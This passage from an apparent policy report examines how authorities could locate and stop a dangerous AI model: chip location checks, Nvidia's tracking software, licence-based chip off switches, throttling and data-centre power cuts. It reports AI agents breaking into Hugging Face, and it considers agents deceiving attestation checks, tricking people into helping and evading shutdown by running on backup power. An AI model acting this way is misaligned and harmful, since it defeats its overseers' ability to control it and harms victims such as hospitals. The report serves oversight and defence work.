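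Knowing which country a chip is in helps catch smugglers, who need to get chips across a border, but someone trying to stop a dangerous model needs the address of a building and ideally the number of a rack. Network delay can't locate a chip that precisely, but it can be used to check a recorded location. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest creating a central registry that ties each chip to a particular location and placing many landmarks near countries where smuggling is likely. Responders could look up a chip's address in the registry and use a timing check to see whether it was plausible.

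The system would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. But chips in a crate or a warehouse can't respond to the landmarks, so the system would miss any that disappear before someone installs them.

### Nvidia's location software

In 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated chip shipment tracking as ready to use, but gave hardware-based location tracking their lowest rating, for technology without a working prototype. Researchers have since shown a basic version of the delay check on H100 chips, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, now has a location check in use.

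Nvidia began with optional monitoring software, announced in December 2025, that customers would install themselves. The company said that the software could read data from a chip but not change anything, and that Nvidia's chips had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, is free and reports temperature, power use, workload and faults. It can also attest a chip's firmware, daily or on request, but Nvidia supports this only on its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

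The software is no longer optional for some customers. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join the monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia expanded its export compliance programme. It now requires all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to show where their chips are, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

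Nvidia's location-tracking system covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates where they are partly from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), which isn't a strong source. If that count is right, Nvidia is tracking roughly 1 percent of the world's AI computing power.

Nvidia says it aims to combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Three days after the announcement, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A smuggler won't install the software, but the requirement makes missing chips easier to notice. A neocloud that bought 5,000 chips and can show only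 3,000 would have to explain where the other 2,000 are.

The requirement is poorly targeted for an emergency because it doesn't cover the data centres of large American companies, where frontier models mostly run. Responders can at least telephone those companies. The software would be more useful if a stolen model were running at a small foreign provider that responders hadn't thought to contact.

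### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make tracking a legal requirement for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced it in May 2025, and it has supporters in both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

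The committee's version would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose location checks by signal delay, but it could choose inspections or written statements from companies instead. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, sensibly objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

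The bill was not yet law in mid-November 2026. Negotiators were considering including it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes, and expected to publish the final text in December. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) carried a report that senators planned to include it.

Chipmakers and the bill's supporters disagree about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman cosponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives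 never put that in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, complains that trade associations want proof that the technology works worldwide before anyone can require its use worldwide. Nvidia's own rollout has since made the claim of infeasibility hard to defend.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raises a different objection, that compulsory location features could give hackers a new way into the chips. Any software that answers outside requests can be attacked, so the risk is real, but it is smaller for a function that only reports information than for one that can turn a chip off. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that an earlier draft banned features that could disable a chip without due process and postponed any throttling until after a study.

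Even if the bill passes, it will do little about a dangerous model running in Virginia, because it covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries.

### How far to trust the reply

Attestation can be trusted only while the chip's key stays secret. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that Nvidia did not design its protections to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip.

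How much this matters depends on who is trying to deceive the verifier. A government or smuggling ring that owns the building has physical access to the chips and plenty of time. An AI agent working through a stolen account has neither, though it might pay or trick someone into helping. Attestation should therefore be more reliable against an agent on an honest company's machines than against a dishonest owner. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, they were running on machines whose owners wanted to stop them after realising what was happening.

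Tee and Happel suggest identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences, so the check no longer depends on a stored key. They ran a test program on 24 Nvidia H200 chips and recorded slight differences in timing between the parts of each chip. A single new run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better match of two runs was always right. The work is promising but very early, and nobody has shown that the fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages or heats up, or that they can distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and if that time varied by 1 percent, an estimate of the chip's distance could be off by as much as 2,900 km.

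Chips that nobody has tampered with can also fail attestation. Nvidia warned customers that a legitimate memory repair had changed the measurements of some Hopper chips, and that older drivers (the software a computer uses to control the chip) wrongly reported a mismatch. If one untampered chip in 10,000 failed its daily check, a fleet of 100,000 would produce ten false alarms a day. Telephoning the data centre is therefore a better response to a failed check than disconnecting it.

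A missing reply is even harder to interpret. The chip may be switched off or have lost its connection, or its owner may be hiding it. The fault can also lie with the verifier. Intel's combined check depends on Nvidia's attestation service, and if that service is slow or unavailable, Intel issues no result. Anyone planning to cut off machines that stop replying would first need to confirm that the checking system was working. Otherwise, a fault at Nvidia could cut off customers' machines everywhere.

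### Chips that can't answer

Many chips already in use lack a suitable attestation feature, or have one that their owners have never turned on. Firmware updates could add location checks to some of them, since the prototype worked on an H100. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably too weak, and that reliable checks might need new chips.

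Replacing the old chips would take a long time. Avellar and Grunewald cite a US research centre that replaced only about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 A100 and H100 chips a year because of faults. Companies usually retire chips because better ones are available, well before they break, so a second-hand H100 could keep running a model for years. Nvidia's service also can't verify chips from other companies, such as Google or Huawei.

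Officials can find these chips only by older methods. Avellar and Grunewald compare several ways of checking where exported chips are:

| Method | How it works | Their rating |
|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Follow a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records | Low |
| Video inspection | Fixed cameras or staff show inspectors the machines | Medium |
| Site visit | Inspectors check the machines and their serial numbers | High |
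| Random return | The owner sends a chosen chip to an embassy or trade office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours | High |
| Signal delay | Landmark servers time the chip's replies | High |

The rating for signal delay seems generous for a method that a determined owner can interfere with, but Avellar and Grunewald consider a check worthwhile if it makes cheating more expensive. Site visits can also fail. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replica servers with convincing labels in place of machines already shipped to China. A signed reply from a running chip would have been a useful second test, because a non-working replica can't produce one.

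All the physical checks are too slow to begin during an emergency. They are useful for building an accurate record beforehand, so that responders know which companies to call and what equipment to expect at each site.

### Privacy and control of the keys

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a location check in which a tamper-resistant processor works out its own position and reports only that it is somewhere permitted. This would suit export controls and protect the owner's privacy, but it would be much less useful for finding a particular machine.

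Existing systems collect more. Nvidia gathers internet addresses and a unique identity for each chip to run its attestation service. Fleet Intelligence also sends Nvidia figures on power use and workload, which could suggest when a developer has started a large training run. A developer might reasonably want to keep that from its chip supplier, especially one that also sells to its rivals. Nvidia has published the code of the program that collects the data, so customers can at least see what it sends.

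Outsiders know less about the chips themselves. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) uses scattered sources to reconstruct how Nvidia's protections work, because the company has not published a full specification. The developer on Nvidia's forum could list every step of the check but had to ask what some of the measurements covered.

Nvidia has a powerful position because the certificates of all its chips depend on its key. Customers can check a chip's signature themselves, but they still rely on Nvidia for the list of approved firmware measurements. If Nvidia removed a firmware version from that list, every chip using it would start to fail attestation. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in its customers' chips passing. A foreign government might worry instead that Washington could pressure Nvidia, as an American company, to fail the chips of a country it was in dispute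 with.

Avellar and Grunewald would let the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, share the checking with exporters and independent auditors. Nobody has yet set up a system to accredit the auditors. Most of what a verifier needs isn't secret, so several organisations could each keep a copy of Nvidia's public keys and approved measurements and run the check separately. They would still depend on Nvidia for updates, but responders could check a chip even if Nvidia's attestation service failed.

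## Limits built into the chips

A chip that can prove which software controls it could also be designed to block itself from running. Researchers have proposed two main ways to stop or slow an AI system with such chips. A chip might require an operating licence that somebody must keep renewing, and slow down or stop when the licence lapses. Alternatively, a command might slow the chip while it is running. Shipped chips already contain many of the necessary parts, but nobody yet uses either method as an emergency control on AI.

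### How an operating licence works

The best-known proposal is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It would put a security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would block the chip unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS mainly wanted to make smuggled chips useless, but a regulator could use the same module to stop a dangerous system.

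Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple version that a manufacturer might add to existing chips through a firmware update. The licence is a small digital file, and it goes through four stages:

1. Issue. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number. If the regulator approves, it writes a licence containing that number, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). It then signs the file with its private key.
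2. Check. When the chip starts up, it searches its memory for an unused licence, compares the identity number with its own and checks the signature. If it finds no valid licence, it reports an error and won't compute anything.
3. Expiry. The chip records that it has used the licence and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts.
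4. Renewal. The chip searches for another licence. If the regulator has supplied one, work carries on. If not, the chip stays off.

The regulator therefore stops a chip by not renewing its licence. The owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block an order to switch off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable remote off switch. It works even if the chip has no internet connection and the regulator doesn't know where it is.

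When a chip's licence lapses, the chip can slow down instead of shutting off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND design in which the chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. A model that usually writes 50 words a second would then write one every two seconds.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that the meter could count running time, electricity, arithmetic operations or the amount of data moved to and from memory instead of clock cycles. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and he only wanted to turn chips on or off.

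### How long a refusal takes to work

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second, would use them up in

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.41 × 10⁹) ≈ 709,000 seconds ≈ 8.2 days

The delay is longest if the regulator renews a licence just before learning of the danger. Petrie would also let chips store several licences, so that a late renewal doesn't interrupt anyone's work, and a chip would use up its spares before it stopped. If each licence lasts for a time T and the chip holds s spares,

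longest delay = (s + 1) × T

| Each licence lasts | Longest delay, no spares | Longest delay, two spares | Renewals per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 3 hours | 8,760 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 3 days | 365 |
| 8.2 days | 8.2 days | 25 days | 45 |
| 90 days | 90 days | 270 days | 4 |

Hourly licences would make the regulator's refusal take effect within an hour. For 100,000 chips, they would require about 28 renewals a second, which computers could handle easily. But an hour's fault at the licensing service would stop every chip without a spare licence. In a later design, described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) prefers licences that last for days, which leaves time to repair a broken connection or deliver new licences by satellite or courier.

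An 8.2-day licence is little use against a fast attack. A chip whose licence was renewed on 10 July 2026, the day before the Hugging Face break-in began, could have kept running until 18 July, several days after the break-in ended.

Limits built into the chips make more sense when the owner won't cooperate or nobody can find the building. In the invented cyber operations case, a regulator could refuse to renew the licences of the firm's chips. It wouldn't have to trace every network carrier, cut the power to other tenants, or get the agreement of the firm or the colocation company. The hospitals under attack might still have to wait a week for the existing licences to expire.

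The regulator would need to know which chips to refuse, and a refusal would stop everything those chips were doing. If a cloud provider had divided a chip among several customers, all of them would lose service. Refusing specific chips would still be far more precise than switching off a building.

### Flexible guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a more ambitious system, in which a second processor, the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it. A sealed enclosure around both would detect tampering and erase the chip's secret keys if anyone broke in. The guarantee processor could do more than switch the chip on or off. For example, it might require a licence only for very large training runs, or let a model run only with certain safeguards.

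The guarantee processor would have to install an update about every three months or block the AI chip. The authority in charge could shorten this interval if the risk grew. But the change would presumably reach the chips in an update, so the authority would have to act before the emergency.

The feature most relevant to stopping a model is control over its weights. The guarantee processor could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could decrypt and run them. A stolen copy would be unusable, and stopping the approved chips would stop every working copy. This would remove one of the biggest obstacles to stopping a model, but only if no unencrypted copy had ever left the protected chips.

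The guarantee processor can't detect what people intend to do with a model's output. Searching a program for security flaws takes the same calculations whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, so somebody outside would still have to notice an attack.

Under the proposal, some basic uses would also remain available after a licence lapsed, which limits the power of whoever issues licences. These might include any work on a small enough group of chips, or running particular models that the authorities had approved as safe. This could leave a serious gap in an emergency, because one copy of a frontier model fits on a single server or rack, so an allowance big enough for a small business might be big enough for a dangerous agent. Permanently approving a model is also risky, as noted in the proposal, because people may discover its dangers long after its release.

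### Slowing a running chip

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), Ma and Forzani of Princeton University describe a way to slow AI work without stopping the chip, by restricting its memory system. An AI chip constantly moves numbers between its memory and its arithmetic circuits, so it slows down if the numbers arrive late, even though the arithmetic circuits still work normally.

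Ma and Forzani simulated an A100 and chose four limits. Three affect the chip's main cache, a fast memory that all its processing cores share. The fourth affects the small memory inside each core. They measured how the limits affected the two phases of inference, which are reading the prompt and writing the answer one token at a time. The table shows how far performance fell when they cut a resource to one eighth or made a delay eight times longer.

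| Limit | Drop while reading the prompt | Drop while writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer delay before the cache responds | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer responses from the cache | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous uses of each core's memory | 63% | 17% |

An 80 percent drop in speed makes work take five times as long, but each limit mainly affects one phase. Suppose a task normally takes 40 seconds of reading and 60 seconds of writing. The longer cache delay would barely change the reading time but would stretch the writing to 300 seconds, making the total about 340. Adding the smaller cache would bring the total to roughly 500 seconds, if the two limits didn't interfere with each other.

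For the three limits that mainly affect reading, performance settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, or about 4 to 57 microseconds on an A100. (The paper equates 80,000 cycles with about 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a mistake.) Each limit would need at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits, a negligible addition to a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

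Ma and Forzani also tried the limits on six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics software. Most slowed far less than the AI work did, though restricting the cores' own memory badly affected one physics simulation. Switching off cores slowed nearly everything. The memory limits would therefore cause little disruption for many scientists who shared a chip with a dangerous model, but they would also slow someone else's chatbot, because it uses memory in much the same way as the dangerous model.

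All these slowdowns come from simulations of one chip design from 2020. Ma and Forzani expect similar results on newer chips because the memory systems are broadly alike, but nobody has built a chip with these limits and tested it.

They also leave it to others to detect the danger, suggesting that the trigger could come from a detector on the chip or a signed command from a trusted authority. The chip can change its limits in a single clock cycle, but checking the signature takes longer, and deciding to send the command could take much longer. OpenAI's new procedure, for example, gives staff 30 minutes after an alert to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause a model. Unless software triggers the slowdown automatically, one that takes effect in microseconds has little practical advantage over one that takes a few seconds.

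An uncooperative owner could block a command from outside, just as they could block a remote off switch. A chip that ran slowly by default and reached full speed only with a current licence would avoid this problem, as in the RAND design that Ansari describes.

A slower agent can still do damage. At one fifth of its normal speed, it would take five days to do a day's work, unless it could get five times as many chips. Slowing it is most useful if people spend the extra time investigating and closing its accounts.

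### What chips can already do

Companies already sell chips with many of the parts these proposals need, but they built those parts for other purposes.

| Function | Status |
|---|---|
| Refusing to start with firmware the manufacturer didn't sign | In Nvidia's H100 |
| Counting operations and data transfers | In the H100, for measuring performance |
| Unlocking extra functions with a paid licence | Sold as Intel On Demand |
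| Slowing one kind of work | Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining this way in 2021 |
| Dividing up a cache or lowering a chip's clock speed | Common, for sharing chips and saving power |
| Stopping an AI chip when a regulator's licence lapses | Proposed |
| Enforcing flexible rules from a sealed enclosure | Proposed |
| Limiting memory in an emergency | Simulated |

Nvidia's mining restriction is a useful precedent for a basic licence. Nvidia had to distinguish mining from other work, whereas the licence only has to turn the chip on or off, so Petrie thought it would probably be simpler to write. In 2024 he roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and that manufacturers could deploy a version within a year.

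In April 2026, Ansari still classed chip off switches as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Fist (2024) describes a related demonstration from November 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. This showed that the principle works on an ordinary processor, but not that it could control a data centre full of AI chips.

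The existing features also face fairly weak attempts to defeat them. Most Intel customers won't take a processor apart to avoid a licence fee, but a government or a criminal group might put great effort into unlocking thousands of AI chips. CNAS says the technology would need hardening before anyone relied on it against such attackers.

Petrie's 2025 design is meant to provide that protection by scattering thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each would check its own licence and control some simple but essential function, so anyone trying to unlock the chip would have to defeat most of them without breaking it. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up only about 0.5 percent of an H100. But an update can't add them to existing chips, so manufacturers would have to build new ones.

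### Replacing the chips already in use

CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop chips that are secure enough. Ansari cites an estimate that those chips would take about four more years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

An estimate based on chip lifetimes gives a similar result. Petrie (2025) assumes that a chip lasts five years. If the world's stock stayed the same size and the chips were evenly spread in age, owners would replace a fifth of them each year. Three years after chips with the mechanism went on sale, 40 percent of the stock would still lack it. Owners would replace the last old chips after five years, which is six and a half to nine years after development began. A programme that started in December 2026 would finish between mid-2033 and late 2035.

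The actual stock of chips is growing, which reduces the share made up of older chips. If the stock doubled every year, they would make up only about an eighth of it after three years. But a dangerous model could still run on them.

The stock of chips without licences would also keep growing while engineers developed the new ones. If it doubled every year from Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100 equivalents, it would reach about 57 million after 18 months and 320 million after four years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* therefore puts a high value on anything that works on existing chips.

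Five years may also be too short a lifetime, because chips seldom break and owners can sell them second-hand. And the estimate assumes that every manufacturer joins in, including those in China.

A firmware update could cover some of the old stock much sooner. Judging from Nvidia's public documents, Petrie thought the H100 had the necessary security features, but it may not stop owners from reinstalling old firmware, which is a problem here too. Firmware licences might work with large companies that have a lot to lose by cheating, but they are a poor defence against a determined owner. Petrie suggested making the update a condition of keeping the warranty or of approval to buy more chips.

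Manufacturers could also install a licensing function and leave it switched off. CNAS points out that governments needn't use such features as soon as chips have them. Installing the function in advance would save years in a later crisis, but customers would have to trust whoever could switch it on.

### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia opposes building such limits into chips at all. Its statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says they would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, wrote it after a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

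Reber compares a built-in kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He says the machines that contain Nvidia chips include CT scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems. He also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Reber argues that the government's access undermined users' confidence.

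Part of this objection doesn't apply to the proposals. Reber mostly objects to controls that could disable a chip without its owner's knowledge, whereas owners would know about an operating licence and apply for it themselves. CNAS would also use licences mainly on data-centre AI chips, which should leave out most scanners and games consoles. CNAS (2024) later cited the Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as a good design. The comparison is a little generous, because the Secure Enclave mostly protects the device's owner, while an operating licence restricts what the owner can do.

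Reber's warning about a single point of failure is harder to answer. A hacker who stole the regulator's signing key could approve chips that should be off, though the key alone wouldn't let them turn off anyone else's. A long failure of the licensing service could turn off everyone's chips at once. Petrie proposes keeping backup keys in several places and making licences last for days, but longer licences also delay a deliberate shutdown.

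Ordinary faults would also be a problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* warns that even rare false alerts could interrupt training on a large cluster. If each chip wrongly halted once every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 false halts a day.

Foreign buyers are already suspicious of American chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report in which China's cyber regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied it. Chips that really had such a feature, under the US government's control, would be very hard to sell in China, since even a feature that Nvidia says doesn't exist has caused trouble there.

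Ansari expects many countries to reject a remote switch that gives another state so much power over them, and calls the idea politically "speculative" for that reason. Countries that objected could buy chips from other suppliers, which would leave more of the world's computing power outside the system.

### Requiring several signatures

The designers' main answer to both hackers and suspicious governments is to divide control. Petrie's 2024 design could require signatures from two thirds of an approved group of regulators. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that all or most of a group of states might have to sign each licence. It also proposes publishing the design so that every government could inspect it.

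But dividing control has an awkward effect on a chip that stops when nobody renews its licence. Requiring more signatures makes it harder to approve a chip improperly, but it also makes the chip easier to shut down. If n governments share control and k of them must sign, then n − k + 1 can stop the chip by refusing. With five governments:

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop the chip |
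|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

If all five governments had to sign to keep the chips running, any one of them could turn off everybody's chips in a trade dispute. If one signature were enough, a single government could keep a dangerous system running against the wishes of the other four. Requiring a simple majority avoids both problems, but the chips would stay on if only two governments believed the alarm.

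By contrast, each extra signature required for a direct command to slow a chip makes the command harder to abuse, but also gives a dangerous system more time while officials in another capital decide.

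## Cutting or reducing electricity

A utility could cut power to a data centre running a rogue AI system without knowing which model it was or who owned the machines. All chips already need electricity, whereas chips that also need an operating licence are years away. But cutting power works less well than people expect, because engineers design data centres to survive power cuts and American officials have no quick legal way to order one.

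### How a data centre keeps running

A large data centre takes power from the high-voltage transmission network through a substation, which lowers the voltage. It also has batteries, and usually diesel generators, in case that supply fails. Some new sites have their own gas-fired power plant, which may be their main supply.

When the grid supply stops, the backup systems take over in turn. Small energy stores inside Nvidia's newest servers respond within milliseconds, according to occamedge's newsletter article *Dark Gigawatts*. Uninterruptible power supplies, which are banks of batteries, respond in under a second. They typically last only minutes, long enough for the diesel generators to start. If everything works, the chips keep computing throughout.

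Suppose a site uses 100 megawatts (MW) and has enough diesel for 48 hours at full load. The 48 hours is an assumption, and real sites vary. After losing the grid, the site could still use

100 MW × 48 hours = 4,800 megawatt-hours

In two days, the site's backup diesel generators would produce about as much electricity as 450 American homes use in a year. If each AI chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site has about 70,000 chips. At a hundred chips per copy, it could run 700 copies of a frontier model for two days after the power cut. At half load the fuel would last four days, and a diesel delivery would extend that further.

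An agent at this invented site could have carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in on diesel.

### Using less power, or none

Curtailment is an ordered or agreed cut in the electricity a site draws from the grid. The site stays connected, and its operator usually decides which machines to slow down. Disconnection cuts off the grid supply to everyone in the building.

Curtailment limits the power a site takes from the grid, not the computing its chips do, so it may not slow a dangerous AI system. Suppose officials tell the 100 MW site to draw 30 percent less. The operator would probably postpone work that can wait, and an agent using 1 percent of the site's power might not slow down at all. The operator could also replace the missing 30 MW with its own generators and keep all computing at full speed. At that rate, the 4,800 megawatt-hours would last 160 hours, or nearly a week.

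A cooperative operator could throttle the relevant machines. Reducing a site's power has more effect on a very large training run, which needs most of the site's chips at once, unless the operator replaces the lost power.

### Contracts and the Texas law

Grid operators already ask large customers to use less electricity when supplies are short, and often pay them for it. Texas put several such arrangements into law with Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025. They apply to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state.

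One is a voluntary programme in which customers that use at least 75 MW can reduce their demand or switch to backup generation, according to Utility Dive. The law firm McGuireWoods describes it as a competitive service, with ERCOT buying reductions ahead of an expected emergency. Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* says that customers get at least 24 hours' notice. That is reasonable for a heatwave, but a cyberattack would require a much faster response.

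ERCOT can also order some large customers to run their backup generators or cut their demand, if their backup could cover at least half that demand. According to Compute Law Blog, which is not a strong source, ERCOT must exhaust nearly every other service available on the electricity market before giving such an order.

The strongest provision in the Texas law requires utilities to be able to curtail large customers during firm load shed, meaning deliberate blackouts that stop the whole grid from failing. Customers that provide a critical service are exempt. The rule covers only sites that take power at transmission voltage and connected after 31 December 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. Sites must install the necessary equipment before connecting.

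This equipment is the closest thing to a ready-made power switch for data centres. It could save responders a lot of time in an AI emergency, but the law lets utilities use it only when the grid is in trouble, so they could not use it to stop a rogue agent while electricity was plentiful.

The law's disclosure rules may be more useful. Large customers have to tell their utility about their backup generation, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. Anyone considering a power cut would need to know how long the site could run without the grid.

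A similar scheme is coming to the much larger area where PJM runs the grid, which covers the District of Columbia and 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, including Virginia. According to ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*, a weak source, PJM will curtail data centres of 50 MW or more during shortages from June 2027. The data centres will be paid and will usually get between 30 minutes and a few days' warning.

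### Section 202(c)

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the US Secretary of Energy emergency powers over the electricity system. The secretary can use them in wartime, during shortages or for "other causes", without first holding a hearing. The wording on causes is broad, but the section authorises temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity. It would be very strained to read this as a power to disconnect a customer because of what its computers are doing.

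In 2026 the Department of Energy began using section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act on data centres. The first order, issued during a winter storm, ran from 24 to 27 January (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c): ERCOT 202-26-01*, 2026). It let ERCOT direct data centres and other large customers to run their backup generators as a last resort before or during a level 3 emergency, the stage at which grid operators order blackouts. Wittenberg called the approach novel and warned that diesel fumes could harm people living nearby (*Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, 2026).

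The US Department of Energy estimated that the country had more than 35,000 MW of unused backup generation, according to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026). The Texas order exempted generators serving critical needs, including those at defence sites. PJM told its members that they had to comply with the PJM order, though whether a particular generator served a critical need would depend on the facts.

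These orders can come quickly. Order No. 202-26-23 came one day after PJM applied for it in May 2026, and Order No. 202-26-33 took three days in June. The department issued Order No. 202-26-41 on 1 September, the day PJM asked for it. Local utilities then help carry out the instructions.

These orders would not stop an AI system, however, because data centres that leave the grid keep their chips running on their own generators. In its May application, PJM (2026) explained that this switch could help it avoid cutting off power to people's homes. A shutdown order would also have to stop the generators, which none of these orders does.

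The arrangements differ in speed, but all of them respond to trouble on the grid.

| Arrangement | Who gives the order | How fast | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid reductions in Texas | ERCOT, under a contract | At least 24 hours' notice | Expected shortage |
| Backup or reduced demand in Texas | ERCOT | After it exhausts most market options | Severe shortage |
| Curtailment during Texas blackouts | ERCOT, through the local utility | Probably minutes | Blackouts to protect the grid |
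| PJM's planned scheme | PJM | 30 minutes to a few days' warning | Shortage, from June 2027 |
| Section 202(c) orders on backup power | Energy secretary authorises, grid operator directs | Up to three days in these cases | Last resort before or during blackouts |

### The Brown paper's argument

The Brown University paper that set out the six-step ladder is mainly about this gap in the law. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States had to cut an AI system's power tomorrow, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law".

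Heatmap explains that electricity law does not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. Nor does the law provide for a computer in one building suddenly endangering people thousands of miles away. American utilities generally have to serve customers who pay their bills, and the usual exceptions, such as unpaid bills and dangerous wiring, are unrelated to what a customer's software does.

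Colgan and colleagues are most concerned about a mid-sized emergency, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable machines and the companies involved won't stop it. If civilisation were at stake, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. In a mid-sized emergency, a utility's manager and lawyers would probably want to see a valid order before disconnecting a paying customer.

The paper lists five ways such an order could fail, including trouble finding the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

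Finding the agent is hard because many sites can run a model, including small, inconspicuous ones. A proposed federal register may help with the largest. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has drafted rules that would require data centre owners and operators to register if a site uses at least 50 MW and connects at 100 kilovolts or more. A single rack running a frontier model might use around 0.1 MW, so it could easily be in a building too small for the register.

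The first legal uncertainty is which government has the authority to cut the power. States mostly regulate local utilities' service to customers, while federal regulators oversee wholesale markets and transmission between states. A federal order to disconnect one building would therefore intrude on an area that states usually control. A governor might have clearer authority over the utility but know much less about the AI system, particularly if its victims were in other states.

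Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route if the companies refuse to act, and they call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop". They also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The criticism is fair, because a president with an undisputed right to order a shutdown would still need someone to find the site, isolate it and deal with its generators.

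The argument about speed is less conclusive. Even a slow power cut could stop an agent that can't quickly restart elsewhere, which is the only kind the paper considers. A shutdown on the fifth day would be better than none, although the agent could keep attacking hospitals until then.

### Virginia's data centres leave the grid

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Their summary doesn't name the events, but the best-documented candidates both happened in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres.

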